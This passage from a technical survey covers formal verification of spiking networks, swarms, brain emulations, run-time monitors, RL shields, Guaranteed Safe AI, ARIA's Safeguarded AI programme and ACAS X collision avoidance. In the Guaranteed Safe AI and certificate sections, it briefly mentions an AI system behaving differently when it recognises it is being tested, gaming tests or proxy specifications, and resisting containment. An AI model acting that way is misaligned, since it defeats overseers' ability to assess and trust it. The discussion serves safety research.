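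The contracts in the title are meant to extend such proofs to larger networks. A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Suppose two neurons form a chain, and each guarantees that it will respond to a spike within 5 milliseconds with a probability of at least 99%. The chain then responds within 10 milliseconds with a probability of at least 98%, because the chance that either neuron fails is at most 1% plus 1%. This can be worked out without examining the two neurons together. However, Yao and colleagues leave most of the work on contracts for whole networks to future research.

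Without contracts, the number of states grows very quickly. Zandian Jazi and colleagues counted the states that short chains of neurons can reach. They also tried rounding every weight to a whole number from −3 to 3.

| Neurons in chain | With recovery periods | Without recovery periods | With rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| 3 | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
| 4 | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |

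The checker exceeded its 2-gigabyte memory limit on a network of five neurons with recovery periods. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that the most detailed model is feasible for chains of up to four neurons, or eight with rounded weights. The simplest models allow somewhat more than ten neurons.

The rounded network can behave differently from the original. For example, a neuron with two inputs of weight 50 and a threshold of 120 doesn't fire when both inputs pulse at once, because they add up to only 100. After rounding, each weight becomes 2 and the threshold becomes 4, so the same two pulses make it fire. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove a limit on such errors, but it is loose. For this neuron, the limit guarantees agreement between the two versions only when the inputs add up to less than about 87 or more than about 187, and two inputs can't add up to more than 200. A proof about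 the rounded network is therefore a weak guarantee for the original unless the total input to each neuron stays far from its threshold.

### Spiking controllers

Constraint solvers can handle larger spiking networks, at least for simple properties. Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) studied three pendulum controllers and two adaptive cruise controllers in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*. They converted each from an ordinary trained network into a spiking one, which uses less energy on suitable hardware.

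The spiking units in these controllers emit pulses of whole-number size and carry the remainder over. A unit whose ordinary output would be 4.6 first emits 4 and keeps 0.6. At the next step it has 5.2, so it emits 5 and keeps 0.2. Its average output over many steps approaches 4.6. More steps make the copy more accurate, but also slower.

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the copy's output stayed within the range they had calculated for the original network. They described the copy as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, then used a solver to search for a counterexample, as Reluplex does for ordinary networks. Two controllers passed, one with 10 hidden neurons using 10 steps and one with 50 hidden neurons using 6 steps. Each proof took less than four seconds.

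The other three failed at every number of steps for which the copy was accurate enough to check. For one of the pendulums, the mean squared error fell from 0.041 with 4 steps to 0.001 with 18, but the output could still reach about −0.51, above the limit of −0.54. A copy can match its original closely on average and still lack a property that the original has. Longer runs were also much harder to analyse. Checking this controller and bounding its output took 0.2 seconds with 4 steps and more than an hour with 17.

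Such a violation isn't necessarily dangerous, because the limits came from the original network's behavior, not from what the pendulum can tolerate. A pass also doesn't show that the pendulum stays upright, because the check covers only one decision by the controller and not the long series of decisions and movements that follows.

### Chip variation and learning in use

All these proofs assume fixed weights and leaks. Digital chips can reproduce these values exactly, but on analogue chips a leak is a physical process that varies with manufacture and temperature. Some brain-like chips also change their weights during use.

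The neuron with a threshold of 10 shows what this can do to a proof. If pulses arrive at most every second step, the potential just after a pulse can't exceed

w / (1 − r²)

With a weight of 6 and r = 0.5, the limit is 8. If a manufacturing difference raises r to 0.6, the limit becomes about 9.4, and the neuron still never fires. If learning raises the weight to 7 and r stays at 0.5, the limit is about 9.3, which is also safe. But if both happen, the limit is about 10.9, and the neuron fires at the third pulse. A useful proof must therefore cover every permitted combination of values. Bound propagation can do this by treating weights as ranges, as it does inputs, but the wider the ranges, the less it can prove. The hardware must also keep the weights within those ranges.

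Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that learning on the chip makes audits obsolete, because the chip later changes the weights that an auditor examined. They suggest that chips report what share of their connections has changed in a given period. An operator who saw a sudden rise would know that an old proof may no longer apply. But a low figure is not very reassuring, since the measure doesn't reflect how large the changes are, and Kashif and colleagues say that microscopic differences in weights can alter how a whole network behaves. An operator can avoid the problem by switching learning off after verification, but the chip then loses the adaptability that made it attractive.

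### Robot swarms

Engineers also copy ants and bees by building swarms of simple robots that each follow a few rules. Because they write these rules themselves, each robot is easy to understand, but it is hard to predict what many robots will do together.

Suppose two robots are looking for food. A robot searching alone has a 50% chance of finding some in each step. When both are searching, they get in each other's way, so each has a 40% chance. The probability that both find food within three steps must be at least 60%.

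A probabilistic model checker only needs to keep track of how many robots are still searching. If both are, then after one step both are still searching with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, both have found food with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and one has found food with the remaining 48%. If one robot is searching, it finds food half the time. Applying these rules three times gives:

| Step | Both searching | One searching | Both have found food |
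|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 41.3% | 45.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 68.5% |

The swarm meets the requirement. It would fail a 70% requirement, and the designer would then know to change the rules or allow more time.

Counting robots instead of following each one also makes larger swarms manageable. Twenty robots with five states each have about 95 trillion combinations, but counting only how many are in each state reduces these to 10,626. Konur, Dixon and Fisher applied probabilistic model checking to a foraging swarm in 2012. Counting works only if the robots are identical and their positions don't matter. In a real swarm, position affects whether robots get in each other's way, so someone has to measure how well the assumed probabilities match the robots' behaviour.

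### Validating a brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation would be the most faithful copy, and its supporters could test it against the original brain. An animal responds differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, so a reasonable standard is that the copy's responses should differ from the animal's no more than the animal's own responses vary. The comparison should also rely on data not used to build the copy, and include interventions, such as silencing the same neuron in both. Otherwise, the copy might reproduce the animal's behaviour through a different mechanism.

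In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons. They copied the wiring from a map of a real brain and gave every neuron a leaky integrate-and-fire rule. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which are needed for a fly to start feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and tested these predictions by activating the neurons with light in living flies.

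These are good tests because they include interventions, but they cover only a few behaviours, mainly feeding and grooming, and the model leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. The tests support the model's account of those circuits but do not show that it would behave like a fly in general.

In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, using the measured wiring. They didn't know the properties of the individual cells and connections, so they trained the model to detect motion and let the training set those properties. The resulting activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The model is both copied and learned, and its success suggests that researchers can learn a lot about what cells do from their wiring and a known task.

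Wiring alone may reveal much less. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained artificial networks to imitate others that had the same connections but different cell properties. They found that networks with identical wiring can behave very differently, and that recording even a small share of the neurons can remove much of this uncertainty. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* likewise treats recording brain activity, mapping wiring and building models as three separate capabilities that an emulation requires.

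The comparison treats the original as the specification, so even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a fault that the original and the copy share. For example, an accurate emulation of a reckless person would be reckless. Whether anyone should want that behaviour in a particular job is a question of validation, in the same sense as for other systems.

A perfect match would not make the emulation understandable either. MIRI noted in 2013 that an emulation built with the knowledge of the time would be mostly a black box, even though anyone could search all of its stored data. The data would describe cells and connections, not the reasons for decisions. Exhaustive model checking would not help with 125,000 spiking neurons, because it reaches its limit at around ten.

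But researchers could do experiments on an emulation that are impossible on a living brain. They could record every neuron at once, restart the emulation from the same state, and change one connection at a time, much as Thompson did with the cells of the tone circuit. MIRI expected a working emulation to speed up neuroscience and so rapidly make the human brain more transparent.

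## The case for combining learned parts with proved ones

Nobody can prove much directly about a driverless car's network, a circuit that evolved on one chip or a brain emulation. A fifth camp leaves these complicated parts unproved and instead proves a small part correct, which either limits what the complicated part can do or checks its output.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out at the controls of an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple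 system watches a complex controller and overrides it when necessary. Here the complex controller was the pilot. The designers of Auto GCAS didn't need a theory of how pilots make decisions, so the same arrangement can also protect a system run by a neural network.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces it to a 2001 publication by Sha. A high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally runs the system. A second controller performs less well but is simple enough to prove safe. A runtime monitor selects which one is in charge. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the systems were running.

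The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't stop in time. So the monitor must keep the car in the smaller set of states from which it can still stop. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives the general rule, which is to switch if the system could leave its safe region before the next check.

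Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check:

- In 0.1 seconds the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s.
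- Braking from 20.2 m/s takes another 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.8 m.

The total is about 42.8 m. If the gap is at least that large, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge; otherwise it brakes. At 42 m the car could still stop by braking at once, which takes 40 m, but if it waited another tenth of a second, it might not stop in time.

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle uses an invariant: at every check, the gap is at least v²/10, the distance needed to stop from the current speed v. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if it calculates that the invariant will still hold at the next check, even after full acceleration. Otherwise it brakes, and the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. So if the invariant holds at the start, it always holds.

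This proof does not depend on the learned controller, so it still applies if developers retrain the controller or replace it with an evolved circuit. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage, and it avoids the problem that updates cause for Waymo's record.

The proof depends on how hard the car can brake. On an icy road where it brakes at only 2 m/s², the car would need about 104 m to stop, and a monitor that assumed 5 m/s² could let it hit the obstacle at about 15.6 m/s. A monitor that always assumed ice would be safe in both conditions, but on a dry road it would intervene at more than twice the necessary distance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a compromise: the learned controller stays in control only while the assumptions behind the safety argument hold, which here requires a reliable way to detect ice.

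Other traffic makes it even harder to decide when to switch controllers. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in designing such systems. Its monitor calculates every position the car could reach, and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. A cautious monitor can also stop a system from doing its job. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) built a proved fallback controller for avoiding collisions, and recognised that it and the primary controller could interfere with each other so much that the vehicle made little progress towards its goal.

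### Shields for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using rewards, so the system may do something dangerous while learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that prevents this. Before training begins, a computer constructs the shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets it choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice.

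For example, suppose a car approaches a cliff along a row of squares. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. The computer first marks every state from which all actions take the car over the edge. One such state is speed 2 with no squares left, since even slowing to 1 moves the car too far. The computer then marks every state from which all actions lead over the edge or to a marked state. This adds speed 3 with two squares left, because slowing to 2 uses up both squares and leaves the car at speed 2 with none left, which is already marked. The computer repeats this step until there are no new states to mark.

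The shield permits only actions that lead to unmarked states. At speed 3 with six squares left, the learner may keep its speed or slow down, but with five left it must slow down. If a gust of wind could also move the car, a state would stay unmarked only if some action were safe whatever the wind did.

The work needed to construct a shield depends on the specification and the simplified model, not on the size of the learner. But the model must allow for everything the real surroundings can do that affects safety. If the real car sometimes skids an extra square and the model omits this, the shield may permit an action that takes the car over the edge.

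Monitors and shields both need a safe action to be available at every moment. If the computer marks the starting state, no shield exists. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in midair, and a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no action that is safe in every case. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but refusing could harm someone who asks what to do about an overdose.

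Even a safe fallback controller can be hard to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need for that proof. The backup controller, which may be faulty, generates a sequence of commands, and a trusted component checks that the sequence would keep the system safe before adopting it. If the check fails, the system continues with the last sequence that passed.

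### Certificates and small checkers

Checking an answer instead of the system that produced it also works outside control engineering. An untrusted system searches for an answer by any method and supplies a certificate, extra information that makes the answer easy to check. A small trusted program then accepts or rejects the certificate. When an AI model writes a proof, as in AlphaProof Code, the proof is the certificate and Lean's kernel is the checker.

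The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little anyone needs to trust the system that searched for it. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times reports that the day after the announcement, the nonprofit that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof.

Physical systems can have certificates too. One kind, a Lyapunov function, assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system reaches its target, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. Suppose a controller changes a drone's height error from e to −0.6e at each step. Then e² is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to 0.36e² at each step, so the error shrinks toward zero from any starting height.

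Finding such a function by hand for a neural controller is usually hopeless. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), proposes training a second network as the certificate and using a small checker to confirm that it is valid. The check is needed because training alone doesn't guarantee a valid certificate. In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN refuted half of the properties it checked for such networks.

A checker can also help train the system that searches. David Dalrymple designed a research programme on this subject for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because code can pass tests by handling only the tested cases.

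Many useful answers can't be checked quickly. A program can easily confirm that a delivery route visits every address and is under 100 km long, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take far longer. No short calculation can confirm a medical diagnosis or a forecast of next year's harvest. Checking also takes time, and a rejection leaves the user without an answer. A mathematician can then ask the model to try again, but a car approaching an obstacle needs a fallback.

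### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such checks to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in very capable systems, partly because a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Their alternative combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

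In the simplest arrangement, an AI system proposes an action. The world model calculates what could happen, and the specification states what is acceptable. For instance, it may require the probability of a collision to be below one in a million. The verifier then tries to prove that the action meets the specification according to the world model. If it succeeds, the system may act. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow proofs about the whole AI system instead of about each action. In both cases, the AI system can remain a black box.

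They rank versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low | Intermediate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none | cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | none | hand-written rules for limited properties | everything people might want, in every context |
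| Verifier | none | automated search for inputs that cause failures | proved limit on the probability of failure, short enough for people to check |

We can't model human behaviour exactly, but a proof may not require an exact model. The world model can instead allow a range of behaviour, and the proof must then hold for all of it. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is a person who may walk towards the car at up to 1.5 m/s. The car takes up to 4.14 seconds to stop, and the person could cover 6.2 m in that time. If the monitor requires a gap of 49 m instead of 42.8 m, the car will stop before reaching the person, even if the person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s the whole time.

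The guarantee can also take errors in the world model into account. Suppose someone proves that a system stays safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the system should then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% chance of an hour without failure. Guaranteeing the airliner target of one failure per billion hours would require an ε below about three in 100 trillion. Such a small number would be very hard to justify. Critics also doubt that anyone can model the most serious threats from AI accurately enough for a useful guarantee.

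Since the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring it during use and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations don't match its predictions. Their proposal therefore doesn't replace Simplex and has the same difficulty with tasks that lack a safe fallback.

It also can't prevent a harm that nobody can state. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require finding out what it believes, which is difficult for a black box. Designers could choose a measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system might satisfy it and still cause the harm.

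A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a pedestrian, but an engineer can state that a car must not hit anyone. To prove that the car meets this requirement, the engineer still needs some link between the car's behaviour and the network that interprets its cameras.

### Joining proofs about networks and code

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the difficulty of making that link the embedding gap. Proof assistants are good at reasoning about code and simple physics, but the largest network that anyone had verified entirely in one had only a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers can prove properties of networks with up to millions of neurons, but those properties are about numbers, not the physical things the numbers represent, such as roads or wind.

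Daggitt and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a straight road 6 m wide. A crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre with an error of at most 0.25 m. A small network takes the current reading c and the previous reading p and adjusts the car's sideways speed. The proof that the car never leaves the road has three steps:

1. In the proof assistant Agda, they prove that any controller will do if its output is always within 1.25 of p − 2c when both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre.
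2. The network doesn't receive metres. Other code first rescales readings between −4 and 4 m to numbers between 0 and 1, so 3.25 m becomes 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled current and previous readings and y is the output, the requirement becomes 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.
3. A network verifier called Marabou searches for permitted inputs that violate this requirement. If there are none, the network has the property that the Agda proof needs.

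The proofs can fail to fit together because of the translation in the second step. If someone rounded 0.90625 down to 0.9, Marabou would check readings only up to 3.2 m from the centre. Its answer and the Agda proof would both be correct, but together they would no longer show that the car stays on the road.

Engineers usually write the specification separately for the training software, the network verifier and the proof assistant, and rely on their judgement that the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues built a tool, also called Vehicle, that generates all three versions from one specification written in metres. Car experts can read that specification without knowing anything about machine learning.

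The Vehicle proof assumes that the sensor is accurate to 0.25 m. For a simple sensor, engineers can support this assumption with measurements. But if a second network estimates the position from camera images, someone would have to prove that its error stays within that limit for every image it might receive, and nobody can define that set of images. The braking monitor has the same weakness, because if a learned vision system misses an obstacle, the monitor has no gap to measure and never brakes. For driverless cars, this is probably the most serious limit on what a small proved part can guarantee.

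### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 as an attempt to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people model a domain and then allow only actions with a proof of safety. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams were to apply it to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and a nonprofit was to receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning.

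ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025. General-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money into open-source tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason in the programme's revised plan of May 2026: countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

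By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system, which can reveal missing requirements or false assumptions that the proof would not. An earlier American programme, HACMS, gives some reason for optimism. Its verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

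The theory work also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a grant to Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who co-authored Vehicle, for work on a logic for verified machine learning. Existing projects on physical systems can also run to their planned end, including one that has modelled pharmaceutical supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

The new focus favours problems with precise specifications and solutions that take little compute to check. Success would be good evidence that certificate checking works, but much weaker evidence that anyone can build the world models that Guaranteed Safe AI needs. Ammann hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport as the tools mature, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

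## One collision-avoidance function built as a table and as networks

Explicit and learned systems are hard to compare fairly when they do different jobs, as a compiler and an image classifier do. Aircraft collision avoidance allows a fairer comparison because engineers have built nearly the same function as a table of numbers and as a set of neural networks. Researchers have tried to prove that both versions are safe.

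The systems belong to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft and gives vertical advice, such as "climb" or "do not descend". ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and gives horizontal advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no action is needed. Both are meant to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

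### A table that nobody wrote by hand

Both systems began as tables. For each of a huge number of possible encounters, the table gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the best one. The designers didn't choose these scores. They wrote a model of how aircraft move, with probabilities for what the pilots might do, and set a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for each alert, because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them constantly. A computer then worked out the scores. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule, which the computer applies repeatedly, starting with every score at zero:

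Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in situation s, and R is the immediate reward or penalty. T is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum is over all possible next situations, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory in s′. The factor γ gives later rewards slightly less weight so that the scores converge.

For example, a near-collision might carry a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near-collision is 1% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected scores are −10 and −2, so the system issues the alert. If the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected scores are −0.5 and −1.1, so the table is designed not to trigger an alert, even though one would reduce the risk.

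Anyone can look up an entry in the table, so its form is explicit. But it was made more like a trained network, since people chose the objective and a computer found the behaviour.

### Safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, studied the vertical system, which interpolates between the entries of its table. These entries divide the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly together with the motion of the aircraft. So the researchers first worked out when each advisory is safe, without using the table. They proved their results in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover whose statements resemble Hoare triples but can include differential equations as well as program steps.

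For example, a pilot in level flight may receive an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of g or more. Once the aircraft has reached the required speed, it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet after t seconds, so it is at least 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder at the original height is closing at 400 feet per second, the advisory is safe when the intruder is more than about 2,700 feet away. Climbing harder takes the aircraft further above the intruder, so the result holds for every pilot who complies.

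Jeannin and colleagues wrote two formulas for each safe region and proved them equivalent. The first refers to every future moment, which makes it easy to understand and to prove safe. The second is a list of cases that a computer can check quickly. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses this proof, the second formula is fast enough for an actual controller.

They then compared the regions with a development version of the table, which had 648 billion entries. The check took about eight days on ten computers. Among the roughly 196 billion entries with no earlier advisory in force, about 15 billion gave an advisory outside its safe region when another advisory would have been safe. Many of these were harmless, because the system often waits and issues a stronger advisory later. Under a more lenient standard that allowed one later correction, between 32 million and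 899 million of all the entries failed, depending on how they assumed the pilot would respond.

Some of the advice would cause a near-collision if nothing corrected it. In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 33 feet per second towards an intruder that was 600 feet higher, 20 seconds away and descending at 25 feet per second. If both had continued, they would have crossed altitudes while still well apart and then passed about 560 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would level off about 70 feet higher, the intruder would descend 500 feet, and the two would pass only about 30 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X team had found the same fault through simulation and was already correcting it.

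Jeannin and colleagues say their comparison tests the table but doesn't verify it, because it doesn't cover the interpolated values between entries. They also assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, argue that such restrictions limit what these kinds of guarantees mean in real encounters, and model the encounter as a game instead.

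### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

The table for ACAS Xu took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for the certified computers on aircraft, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 resulting networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds.

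The networks don't reproduce the table perfectly. Julian and Kochenderfer built VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, public systems modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and Xu, and trained networks on their tables. The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time for VerticalCAS and 97.9% of the time for HorizontalCAS.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype. The hours are totals for all the networks tested and exclude runs that timed out.

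| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | held for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | held for all | 7.8 |
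| 4. Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | held for all | 3.5 |
| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | held | 5.4 |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | held | 50 |
| 7. Never a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. After "weak left" with large vertical separation, either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed | 11 |
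| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | held | 28 |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, after "strong left" | 1 | held | 5.5 |

Property 2 failed because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the property. Checking property 8 revealed a real error, an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

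The properties that held rule out some absurd advice, but they don't show that the networks prevent collisions. Property 3 covers aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, too soon for a turn to help. Property 5 covers aircraft at the same height and 250 to 400 feet apart, which is already a near-collision. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so the proofs are not guaranteed to be sound.

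Verifiers have become much faster since then. Reluplex took about ten days to answer 166 questions. ACAS Xu is now a standard set in VNN-COMP, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the time limits for a whole set may total at most six hours. A verifier that answers all the same questions within that limit is therefore at least 40 times as fast, though partly because of better hardware. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows MATLAB users how to check property 6 as a worked example.

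### Networks in closed loop

Proving that a network prevents collisions requires closed-loop verification, which covers the aircraft's motion as well as the network's outputs. The network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and a second later the network gives another advisory based on the new positions.

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a network verifier listed every advisory the network might give anywhere inside it. Equations of motion then gave all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories. The computer repeated this until it found a possible near-collision or stopped finding new cells. If it stops without finding a near-collision, none is possible under the method's assumptions. The method also follows some paths the real system can't take, so it may fail to prove that a safe network is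 safe.

It proved that both VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS avoid near-collisions under strict assumptions. For the vertical system, it assumed that the intruder flew level. For the horizontal one, it assumed that the intruder flew straight, the pilot turned exactly as advised, and both speeds were fixed, with the intruder slightly slower. The proofs took about 5.5 processor-hours for the vertical system and 227 for the horizontal one.

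The vertical proof still worked when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. If the pilot took three seconds to respond, near-collisions became possible in the model, because the network kept reversing its advice before the pilot could follow it. Adding a simple rule that forbids a second reversal solved this. The horizontal proof failed as soon as the aircraft could turn slightly faster or slower than advised. To make the learned system safer, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts in the table's objective, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. The new networks gave more alerts and tolerated turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second.

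Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks received them, which left a finite number of inputs, so a computer could run the networks on each one. It worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft out of range of each other.

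It usually found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such paths without rounding and found that the original networks also let the aircraft nearly collide. This happened even though the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. In the most worrying case, an intruder was catching up from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system turned the aircraft back into danger.

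When Bak and Tran considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks had another near-collision. Simulation would probably have missed it, because only about seven of 150 million random encounters with changing vertical separation ended in a near-collision, and the aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in any of them.

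Safe regions offer another way to prove a network safe. A KeYmaera X proof already shows that an advisory inside its safe region prevents a near-collision at any future time. A network verifier then only has to prove, without simulating the flight, that the network never gives an advisory outside that advisory's safe region. Katz and colleagues suggested this combination in 2017. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the same logic as Jeannin and colleagues to verify neural controllers.

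### The 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion, and one of its categories covers neural controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's results for four tools and 12 problems.

One of the problems is a version of VerticalCAS. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending at one of four speeds. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach each solved eight variants, taking less than 0.4 seconds per variant. They agreed on every result, proving three variants safe and finding violations in the other five.

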